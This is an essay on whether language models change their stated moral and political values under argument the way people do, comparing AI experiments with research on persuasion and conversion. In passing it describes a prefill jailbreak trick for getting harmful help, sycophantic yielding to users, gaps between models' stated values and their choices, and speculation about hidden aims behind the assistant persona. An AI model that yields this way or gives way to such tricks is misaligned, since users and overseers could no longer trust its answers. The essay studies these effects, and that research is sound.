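# Do Language Models Change Their Stated Values the Way People Do?

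## What a model's stated values are, and what the claim says

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. People ask them moral, political and personal questions, and the answers read like those of someone with opinions. These answers often change during a conversation. A model can give a different answer after a user argues, objects or just keeps talking, and in some long conversations it takes on a different character.

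People also change their minds under argument or social pressure, and a few go through a conversion like a religious one, which broadly changes their identity and commitments. Treating the human and machine cases as one phenomenon involves three claims: the influences that change people's values also work on language models, they work on models more easily, and their effects on models don't last as long. Any of these could be true without the others. To see what evidence would bear on them, it helps to know what happens when someone asks a chat product what is right.

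### How a model arrives at an answer

A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, are set by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts badly. This produces a base model, which can continue any text but isn't adapted to a particular use. In post-training, developers adapt it by training it further on chosen examples, and by rewarding outputs that people like and penalising those they dislike. The weights then stay fixed while the public uses the model, until the developer trains it again.

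The context, meaning all the text the model receives when it answers, varies from one use to the next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes the model's whole function as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where each w is a token (a word or part of a word). Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the context, and runs the network again. A paragraph of moral advice takes a few hundred such draws. Because each draw is random, the same question can get different answers, unless the operator sets the software always to take the most likely token.

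This procedure doesn't explain why the result sounds like a polite, well-informed helper, but *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they have both inside knowledge of the models and a stake in them. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a base model has to represent the people in it, including their goals and temperaments, so pre-training makes it able to write in the voices of many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant persona, and makes it the default. On this account, the user is talking to something like a character in a story, and it makes sense to discuss that character's values even if one doubts that the network itself has any.

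The model keeps no running memory of a conversation. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", so to hold a conversation they must send the earlier messages again with each new one. Anthropic describes the same arrangement for Claude. Every message and reply accumulates in the context, which for some models can hold up to a million tokens.

### One question, asked twice

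A dying man asks his nurse whether his estranged son has forgiven him, and the son has not. People disagree about whether the nurse should lie.

A user opens a new chat, describes the case and asks for a one-word verdict, "lie" or "truth". The context holds only the developer's standing instructions and the question. Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives "truth" a probability of 0.8 and "lie" 0.2. Someone who asked the same question in a hundred new chats would get "truth" about eighty times and "lie" about twenty, even though nobody had tried to influence the answers.

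Now suppose the user stays in the same chat and argues in favour of lying for twenty turns, and some of the model's replies concede points. The user then asks for the verdict again in the same words. The weights have not changed, but the model predicts its answer from a context that includes those arguments and concessions. "Lie" might now have a probability of 0.7.

The model's own concessions probably contribute to the change in its stated values. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a conversation extends or overwrites the brief character sketch at the start of a chat, so a user can unintentionally coax the model into quite a different role. Marks and colleagues mention a trick that relies on the same effect. People who want help with something harmful write the opening words of the reply themselves, "Sure, I'm happy to help you", and the model tends to continue in that spirit because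 replies that start that way usually do.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the comparison as p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y the answer, ∅ an empty context and c the accumulated context. A shift is the difference between the two distributions. Most experiments on this subject can be described by their choice of x and c.

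Real conversations go much like the invented one. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a second language model to judge the position in each reply of 300 five-turn conversations, across ten topics, ten models and three kinds of user. The verdict was the same at the end as at the beginning in 31.5% of the conversations, and 44.0% started at odds with the user's side and finished on it. However, the most common change from one turn to the next was from a neutral answer to agreement. Giving up a neutral opening is a smaller change than reversing a conviction, and a count of changed verdicts doesn't distinguish the two.

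### Stated values and operative goals

The verdict about the nurse is a stated value, meaning the position a model gives when someone asks it a moral, political or personal question, regardless of what produces that position. An operative goal is whatever steers a system's choices. The two may differ, in people as well as in machines. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles in their general answers with their decisions in concrete cases.

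Marks and colleagues describe a case in which a model stated a goal it almost certainly did not have. Someone asks Claude Opus 4 what makes it different from other assistants, and the experimenters start its hidden reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, which the model completes with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is the stock example of a disastrous machine goal in writing about AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave the model a drive to do it. They attribute the answer to stories about AIs.

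A model's stated answer may not reflect anything settled beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The user asks a chat model to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, gives up, and asks what the object was. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits every earlier answer, because it had never settled on one. They note that a model with a private scratchpad could write an object down and stick to it. Researchers need to check whether a model's moral answers are also unsettled until it gives them before they describe those answers as changing.

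How far do words and choices diverge in practice? Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured it in a deliberately simple setting. They had four families of model, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two options, such as two drugs that each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. To the choices on 400 such problems per theme they fitted a formula:

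logit(p) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is how much better A is than B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight the attribute seems to carry. The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new problems per theme, but the attribute that contributed most to its prediction matched the one the model named as most important only 61% of the time.

That 61% is rough because two errors affect it in opposite directions. The formula gets the choice wrong about a fifth of the time. In those cases, the attribute it singles out favours the option the model rejected, so a match is next to impossible and the gap looks larger than it is. Some matches are also luck, since at most three of the four attributes can favour the chosen option, and this makes the gap look smaller.

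The size of the gap also depends on how the questions are asked. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare sixteen values in pairs, such as truthfulness against privacy, to get a stated ranking, then derived a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when every question forced a choice and about 0.7 when the abstract comparisons also allowed "equal" or "depends". When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they mostly declined to choose. Giving a model its own stated ranking as a standing instruction did not reliably bring its choices into line, and it widened the gap for the Claude models. Asking for more explicit reasoning may not help much either. Across 4,941 scenarios, *Pseudo-Deliberation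 in Language Models* (2026) found consistent mismatches between the values models expressed and the dialogue they then wrote.

Argument can change a model's stated positions and its actions at different rates. Geng and colleagues had models debate each other for ten rounds and checked both the stated position and the action each model then took in a related task. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, changed its stated position in 24.9% and its actions in 40.0%. Judged by stated positions alone, Claude Sonnet 4 would seem steadier, but its actions changed about as often as GPT-5's.

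Researchers do not agree on where in the system an operative goal would sit. Marks and colleagues describe views ranging from a network that has alien aims and hides them behind the assistant persona to a neutral engine whose only goals belong to the character it simulates. In between, post-training might build a simple mechanism that switches between characters to keep users engaged, although no single character has that goal. One of their experiments weakly suggests that the assistant's preferences also affect text written outside that character. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a harmless dice problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while its base model stayed near even odds across variants of the test. Marks and colleagues count this against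 the extreme view that a model is still purely a predictor of text after post-training. The result does little to decide between the other views, because many of them can explain it. A network with alien aims may have taken on the assistant's preferences, or the assistant's traits may affect everything that a neutral engine writes.

Experiments on persuasion measure stated values mostly for practical reasons. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, with and without an argument in the context, and put it in identical words to human volunteers, whose changes of mind they also measure largely by asking. No comparable method exists for measuring operative goals. Another advantage of the neutral definition is that it leaves open whether values change. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" that shows across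 contexts. That is a reasonable thing to look for, but under this definition a position that the model abandons after twenty turns was never a value, so values cannot change by definition.

### What would count against the claim

One idea is that the same influences change the stated values of both people and models. Geng and colleagues tried five techniques from research on human persuasion: information, social norms, appeals to values, empathy, and cues from high-status members of a group. Finding that these techniques shift a model's stated values is weak support for the idea, because almost any text in the context shifts them a little. The pattern of which influences work, and how strongly, is better evidence. The resemblance would be superficial if techniques that work well on people had little effect on models, or if models shifted just as far for reasons that wouldn't sway a person,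 such as the order of the options.

The claim that models are easier to move than people is about how much their answers change. Testing it requires giving both the same question and the same argument, measuring their answers on the same scale, and subtracting how much each group's answers vary when no one is trying to persuade them. If models then moved no further than people, this part of the claim would be false. It would also lose most of its interest if models moved further only because they give way to anyone who disagrees, since getting a model to agree is different from convincing it.

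One version of the durability claim is true by construction, so no experiment could refute it. A new chat contains none of the twenty turns about the nurse, and the weights never changed, so the verdict goes back to 80 to 20. People can't be reset this way. Some products, however, keep a trace of earlier conversation. Anthropic's *parametric memory and context* describes compaction, in which a summary replaces a conversation that has grown too long, and written memory, in which notes from one chat are added at the start of the next. Either could preserve a changed answer. The version that evidence can refute concerns what happens while some trace of the argument remains. If a shift survived a long stretch of talk on other subjects, or a summary, as well as a human change of mind survives the following weeks, that would count against the claim. Geng and colleagues measured shifts immediately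 after the debate and left the question of decay to later work.

Whether language models change their values as people do matters beyond chat products, because many arguments about advanced AI rely on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis does not apply to language models, because training on human text selects for answers that are both correct and good and so never separates knowledge from values. If that is right, and if systems trained on human text also change their values as people do, then whether an intelligent system keeps its initial goals is partly a question about persuasion that can be studied now. But survey answers are weak evidence about a model's goals, since its stated values can change while the goals that guide its behavior stay the same.

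Drawing a conclusion like that from a changed answer takes eight checks. Their order matters because the later results are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

1. Benchmark: how far people move under argument, and how much of the movement is left weeks later.
2. Baseline: whether the model gives a steady answer at all when nobody is trying to influence it.
3. Shift: how far argument moves the answer beyond that baseline.
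4. Yielding: how much of the shift comes from the reasons, and how much from the mere fact that someone disagrees.
5. Drift: whether long conversations change the character that is answering, as well as the answer.
6. Durability: what remains after a change of subject, a summary or a new chat.
7. Cause: whether the susceptibility comes from the human text of pre-training or from post-training.
8. Inference: what any of this implies about the goals of more capable systems.

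## How people change their values, and how long the change lasts

We need to know how easily people change their minds before we can say that language models do it more easily. Political scientists run randomised experiments on persuasion, which give good numbers for small changes of opinion. Psychologists and sociologists of religion study conversion, mostly through interviews and observation, and they know a lot about how large changes happen but have few reliable numbers for them.

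### What a single message does

In the usual persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to read an argument, then ask everyone the same question. The effect is the difference between the average answers of those who read the argument and those who didn't. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) estimates that an op-ed, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding typically moves answers by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). He also reports that supporters and opponents of a policy move in the same direction and by similar amounts. None of his experiments produced backlash, in which an argument strengthens its opponents' existing views.

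One of his examples used a newspaper op-ed by the American senator Rand Paul, who wanted to replace the tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. Participants rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among online volunteers, Republicans who had read the op-ed gave ratings 1.13 points higher than those who hadn't, and the difference among Democrats was 0.54 points. The effect on policy professionals was about half as large. The same experiment tested four other op-eds. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports an average effect of about half a point, which it describes as very large. The op-eds had almost no effect on attitudes to issues they didn't discuss.

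Survey experiments probably overstate how much people change in everyday life, because they make people read things they would normally skip. The political scientist John Sides raises this point in Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*, a written discussion of the book. But forced reading makes the experiments a better comparison for language models, which can't skip what the user puts in their context.

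Many recent experiments use an AI system as the persuader, and on average AI systems seem about as persuasive as humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a gap of 0.02 standard deviations between AI and human persuaders, too small to distinguish from zero, though results varied widely between studies. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid to talk quiz takers into a right or a wrong answer. Quiz takers gave the answer that a human persuader wanted 59.9% of the time and the one Claude wanted 67.5% of the time, though Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Both percentages include people who would have chosen that answer anyway,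 so they don't measure how many changed their minds.

### How quickly the effect fades

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, went back to the participants in 18 experiments about ten days later and asked the same questions again. He measured what was left with a persistence ratio:

γ = β₁ / α₁

Here α₁ is the gap between the persuaded group and the comparison group right after the message, and β₁ is the gap at the later date. If an argument raises support by 10 points and the gap is down to 4 points ten days later, γ is 0.4. The average γ across the 18 experiments was 0.44.

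The ratio describes groups and can mislead about individuals. Suppose half the sample changes their values at once and then changes back, while the other half changes only later. The ratio is 1, even though nobody who changed at first kept the change.

Some messages lasted far better than others. Evidence on whether capital punishment deters crime kept 93% of its effect, while wording a gun-control question to stress either public safety or individual rights had no effect left after ten days. Coppock explains the difference by treating an attitude as a weighted sum of considerations:

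Y = Σ wⱼ cⱼ

Each c is something a person takes into account, and each w is how much it counts. A change of wording briefly raises the weight on something the person already had in mind, while new information adds a consideration that can last. He used this distinction to predict how long the effect in each experiment would last, and registered ten of the predictions in advance. The effects he expected to fade quickly kept 18% of their initial size, the middle group kept 34%, and the effects he expected to last kept 58%. The initial size of an effect predicted almost nothing about how long it lasted.

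He tracked the effects of the op-eds for longer. They were 52% of their original size after ten days and 50% after thirty, whereas halving every ten days would have left 12.5% after thirty. People seem to lose part of the change early and keep the rest, although only one of the 18 experiments ran long enough to show this. Forgetting could explain the early loss. Or some participants may have first given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, in which case part of the "lost" change never happened.

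The effects of campaign advertising fade much faster. In 2006 the Texas governor, Rick Perry, let researchers randomise when and how heavily his television advertisements ran in 18 media markets. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) report the experiment, which used about $2 million of television and radio time, in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. Pollsters asked voters about the candidates without mentioning the advertisements. Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the television advertisements ran, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials. The following week, the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. The main advertisement showed Texan landscapes and told viewers that the governor was proud of the state, so it gave them little new to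 think about.

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) reached a similar result without an experiment, by matching about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign to records of the advertisements shown in each person's area. It estimated that an advertisement's effect lost half its strength in about four days and that 5 to 10% of the effect lasted six weeks. The four-day figure is uncertain, because estimates ranged from two to eleven days depending on which forgetting curve was fitted. In races for governor, Senate and House, the effects were larger at first but halved within one to two days and left no detectable remainder.

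Those short-lived changes still affected votes. In county voting returns, an advertisement shown the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times the impact, per viewing, of one shown in the preceding six weeks. A temporary change of mind can matter a great deal if the person has to act while it lasts.

Hill and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two ways people form opinions. Some people weigh a message as they receive it and store the updated opinion, which can outlast their memory of the message. Most form an opinion when asked, from whatever they remember, so the message stops affecting their opinion once they forget it. These people somewhat resemble a language model, except that their memory of the message fades, while an argument in a model's context stays there word for word.

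Repeating a message makes its effect last longer, but only for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* gave 2,588 people either one or three messages about climate change. A week later, 83% of the effect remained in the three-message group and 32% in the one-message group. The extra messages didn't make the initial change any larger, and after eight weeks the groups were about the same, with 6 to 8% of people still persuaded. Compared with these results and the advertising results, the 50% of the effect that remained a month after the op-eds looks like the upper end for a single message.

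### Conversations that last

A face-to-face conversation can work better than a message. In 2015 the journal *Science* retracted a celebrated paper on canvassing and same-sex marriage. Broockman and Kalla, who had helped uncover the fraud, then ran a real experiment of the same kind, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). In South Florida, 56 canvassers held conversations of about ten minutes with 501 voters at their doors. They encouraged some voters to take the perspective of transgender people and talked to the rest about recycling, as Broockman and Kalla explained to Retraction Watch in *Science advances incrementally* (2016). The first group was more accepting of transgender people three months later. Their support for a law against discrimination also rose, even after they had seen opposing arguments. PBS's *Brief, face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study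 says* (2016) reported that only about one voter in ten changed.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their own theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person found convincing. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. Participants also became less inclined to believe unrelated conspiracies, and their intentions to act on such beliefs changed. Costello and colleagues have since deposited a data archive that they label a correction, so the exact percentage may need checking against it.

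The conspiracy result is a weaker guide to values than it looks. Whether a government staged an attack is a question of fact, so a well-informed opponent can produce evidence about it, but no document settles whether the nurse should lie to the dying man. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) offers a closer comparison, because its participants discussed political issues with chatbots. Roughly two-fifths of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, which is much nearer to Coppock's figures than to Costello's.

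### Conversion and the company people keep

Coppock's critics also object that his book leaves out group cues, meaning messages about which groups hold which positions. He excludes them to isolate the effect of information. But Sides suspects that group cues make up most of politics, and in research on conversion, belonging to a group matters more than almost anything else.

The psychologist William James, in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), described conversion as a gradual or sudden process in which a divided and unhappy self becomes unified. In his account, religious ideas that had been at the edge of a person's mind move to the centre and become the usual source of their energy. James worked largely from first-person accounts, many of them dramatic, and other people play a small part in his explanation.

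In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), John Lofland and Rodney Stark described a small group in California that expected the end of the world, and listed seven conditions that led people to join. Four concern the person's situation: lasting tension, a habit of seeing problems in religious terms, a sense of being a religious seeker, and meeting the group at a turning point in life. The other three are social: forming a bond with a member, having weak ties to people outside or losing them, and then spending a great deal of time with the group. Lofland and Stark thought this last condition separated "total" converts, who committed their lives, from "verbal" converts, who professed the belief but did little about it. This resembles the difference between a model's stated values and its operative goals.

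David Snow and Cynthia Phillips (1980) later tested the seven conditions on American converts to a Buddhist movement and found that only two social conditions, bonds with members and intensive contact, held up well. In *The Sociology of Conversion* (1984), Snow and Richard Machalek questioned the evidence. Converts reinterpret their past in the light of their new belief, so their stories of crisis and searching may be more a result of conversion than a record of its causes. Snow and Machalek looked instead for signs in how converts talk, such as retelling their life story and explaining everything by a single scheme. Lewis Rambo's *Understanding Religious Conversion* (1993) combined psychological and social accounts in seven overlapping stages: context, crisis, quest, encounter, interaction, commitment and consequences. Rambo treated converts as active participants who seek out and test a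 faith, and said the stages can occur in different orders.

*Religious Conversion and Personality Change* (1999), by Raymond Paloutzian, James Richardson and Rambo, reviews what conversion changes. Basic traits, such as how anxious or outgoing a person is, hardly change. Conversion can profoundly change a person's goals, attitudes, behaviour, identity and sense of what life is for. Much of the evidence comes from people describing themselves after they converted, which is the weakness Snow and Machalek had pointed out. Hindsight may exaggerate the changes, but it is harder to see how it would make basic traits look stable.

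Estimates of how many converts lapse depend on whom the study counts. James cites a survey of a hundred evangelical church members in which 93% of the women and 77% of the men reported some backsliding, mostly a cooling of feeling, and only 6% had given up the faith. But all of them were church members when they answered, so the survey missed many of those who had left. Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) avoided this problem by starting with people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in Britain, which were intensive attempts to convert them. About nine in ten never joined, and most of those who did left within two years, so at most about one in twenty attendees were still members two years later.

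The people who stay usually stay among other believers, who keep repeating the message. Hill and colleagues make a similar point about politics, where steady communication can sustain an otherwise short-lived effect for years. How long a change in people's values lasts therefore depends partly on their surroundings.

### Five features to look for in a model

| Feature | Persuasion in people | Conversion in people | What to look for in a model |
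|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 5 points for a typical message; a fifth off conspiracy beliefs after a tailored dialogue | Large changes in goals and identity, little in basic traits | How far the answer moves beyond its usual variation, and whether manner and character move too |
| Trigger | Information lasts better than a change of wording; backlash is rare | Bonds with members and intensive contact | Whether the same triggers work, in the same order of strength |
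| Number of exposures | One is often enough; repeats slow the early fading | Usually prolonged contact, though some report a sudden change | How many messages or turns the shift takes |
| Durability | Nothing after a week for some advertisements; about half after a month for op-eds; two to three months for the best conversations | Most recruits to one movement left within two years | How much remains later, with the original argument still in the context and without it |
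| Spread to other beliefs and conduct | Almost none from op-eds; some from conspiracy dialogues; advertising affects votes | Wide, reaching daily behaviour and life story | Whether answers to unrelated questions change, and whether actions follow |

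## Checking that a model has a position to change

When a model changes its answer after an argument, the change means little if the first answer was arbitrary. If the answer also depends on the phrasing of the question or the order of the options, the argument may have had no more effect than rephrasing the question would. Survey researchers found the same problem with people more than sixty years ago.

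### Survey answers without attitudes

The University of Michigan asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) reported that on some issues, people's answers in one interview barely predicted their answers in the next. The correlation between answers was also nearly as low over two years as over four. If people had been gradually changing their minds, it should have been weaker over the longer gap. Converse inferred that a minority had fixed opinions and that most of the others answered more or less at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

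The same pattern has another explanation. Suppose everyone has a fixed attitude T, and each answer adds an independent error E. The correlation between any two interviews is then

r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Time does not appear in the formula, so the correlation would be low and flat even if everyone had a real attitude and merely reported it badly. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a reply from 1974, used the same interviews to reject the view that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. It argued that an attitude can produce somewhat different answers at different times and still be an attitude.

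John Zaller and Stanley Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) offers an account between these two. In it, people form an opinion when asked, as in Hill and colleagues' explanation of why the effects of advertisements fade, and the wording, the previous question and the day's news affect which considerations come to mind. A person therefore has no single answer ready, but their answers aren't random, because they draw on their own stock of considerations.

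A language model fits this description quite well, and researchers can estimate the probability of each answer by asking the same question in many new chats, whereas a person would remember the earlier interviews. But the probabilities apply only to the exact wording of the question. Most of the dispute about whether models have positions is about how much the probabilities change with the wording.

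### Answers that change with the question

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". People choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and the test places them on a left–right economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian social scale. By early 2024, twelve studies had given the test to language models, and ten of them told the model to pick an option.

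Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models without that instruction. The most compliant model gave a usable answer to about three-quarters of the statements, and four models gave none. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion in 95 and presented arguments for both sides in 63.

They then made two models choose an answer, using ten nearly identical wordings that asked for the model's "view", "thoughts" and so on. The software always took the most likely token, so random sampling could not change the answers. GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself across wordings on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". For each model, the two most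 distant results were further apart than the test's own placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. However, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording, and on most statements they never changed sides.

Changing the format had a more systematic effect. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them when asked to take a clear stance in a blog post or opinion piece. Mistral did the same with 23 statements. No statement changed from disagreement to agreement. Random answers would have produced changes in both directions, so the cause is more likely a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements or to disagree in essays.

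These were small or early models, but larger ones also proved sensitive to format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because national averages differ much less than individual people do. Still, the format effect is larger than many of the differences between cultures, which is a problem for anyone trying to match a model to a national culture.

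The instability also affected choices. Khan and colleagues had the models compare cover letters that differed only in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Asking for an explanation first significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions.

The values a model expresses can also depend on the length of its answers, at least in small models. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred one ranking of 301 values from each model's short answers and another from its long ones, and found that the two correlated only weakly. For the short answers, models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. One dilemma asks whether Emma should reveal her health status, with honesty and courage on one side and privacy on the other. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and ranked the values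 with an algorithm designed to rate players of team video games. For the long answers, models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference, and values ranked higher the earlier they appeared.

Some of that weakness may come from the measurement. If each ranking correlates with a repeat of itself at only 0.5, the expected correlation between the two rankings is at most √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, even if both measure the same values. Nair and Wang tested for this by sampling ten long answers each time. OLMo 7B's rankings varied so much between samples that its long answers could hardly have matched its short ones. The order of arguments in an essay also reflects writing habits, not just preferences. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models of the time.

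### Answers that stay the same

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion using 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Their score measures how much a model's probabilities of supporting and opposing something vary across versions of a question. It is 0 when the probabilities stay the same and about 0.46 when the answer flips completely.

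Across related questions on American topics, the average inconsistency score (lower is more consistent) was 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for the 84 people who answered the same questions. Models with 34 billion weights or more were about as consistent as people, or more consistent. Llama 3 was inconsistent on the same topics as the people were, scoring about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. The base model was more consistent overall, at 0.12, and its score varied little between topics.

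The comparison favors the models. A model that gives "support" a probability of 0.6 in every version gets a perfect score of 0, even though its sampled answers would vary. A person who leans the same way gets a poor score because they have to say yes or no each time. This may explain some of the base model's consistency. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

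Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the strongest claim for stability. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as "you receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made them answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent. To the choices they fitted this formula:

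P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

P(x ≻ y) is the probability of choosing x over y. Each event has an average utility μ, which is how much the model appears to value it, and a spread σ, which is how much that valuation varies between answers. Φ converts the gap between the two averages, scaled by the spreads, into a probability. If x is one unit better than y and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The formula allows a model to have a real preference even when its choices vary, and it predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

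Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o's rankings correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings and different labels for the options, and barely changed when the question came after long stretches of unrelated computer code.

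However, those correlations cover a wide range of events. An asteroid strike is worse than receiving a kayak under any wording, and easy comparisons like this can keep the overall correlation high even when answers to close ones change with the wording. Persuasion experiments mostly use close comparisons.

Khan and colleagues challenged the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using two response scales. On a scale with four options and no midpoint, it valued lives in some countries more than in others, as *Utility Engineering* had reported. When they added a midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries.

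This doesn't show that the forced ranking was random, since random choices wouldn't have reproduced the inequality. A slight preference could decide every forced choice and no longer show up once the model can answer that the options are equal. Post-training could also have taught the model to call human lives equal whatever its leanings, so we have no more reason to trust the neutral answer. But the two scales would give a persuasion study very different starting points. If an argument then led GPT-4o to favour one country, the five-point scale would show a new preference, while the four-point scale might show only a small change in an existing one.

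### What each instrument can measure

| Instrument | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice questionnaire | Comparing models with each other and with human surveys | Neutrality and refusal; much depends on the options and how the prompt forces a choice |
| Repeated sampling | The probability of each answer to one exact wording | Any change due to wording |
| Paraphrase sets | How far the answer moves when the meaning stays the same | Refusals and concessions in conversation; paraphrases may differ subtly in meaning |
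| Free conversation under pressure | What users meet, including evasions and concessions | A clean baseline, because the pressure is itself an influence |

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the Political Compass Test by citing earlier evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires, though it concedes that fixed choices miss much of how a model reasons about politics. That evidence fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that both models stayed in one quarter of the chart. The direction of a model's lean seems fairly robust, but its size does not, and a persuasion experiment measures changes in size.

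Free conversation is at the other extreme. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* argues that a questionnaire can't register a refusal because it forces an answer, and can't register a concession because nobody is arguing. Its experiments therefore used a second model to play a user who was undecided, in favour or against, on 38 topics. This user either pressed the tested model for its opinion or argued a side without asking for the model's opinion. A model counted as having a position if it took the same side with at least two of the three users and never took the opposite side.

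By that standard, Claude Opus 4.6 had a position on 55% of the topics in both kinds of conversation. Llama 4 Maverick had one on 21% when the user asked for its opinion, but on only 3% when the user simply argued. Across the 13 models tested, the two kinds of conversation led to different classifications on 24% to 74% of topics, depending on the model. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest figure, but it mirrored the user on most topics in both cases, so agreement between the two methods isn't evidence of a position. Each combination of model, topic, user and method was tested in just one conversation, so some of the differences may come from sampling, and the design can't show how many.

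### Fifteen points from wording, five from a debate

In an invented persuasion experiment, someone asks a model whether it supports a policy, using two wordings that mean the same thing and 100 new chats for each. The model says yes 70 times under wording A and 55 times under wording B. After a debate in which the user argues for the policy, it says yes 75 times out of 100 under wording A. That increase of 5 is smaller than the difference of 15 between the wordings, so it is unclear whether the debate changed the model's position.

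Sampling alone could explain the change. The standard error of the difference, meaning its typical chance variation, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.063

or about 6 points, which is more than the 5-point shift. Collecting 10,000 answers per condition would cut the standard error to 0.6 points and rule out luck.

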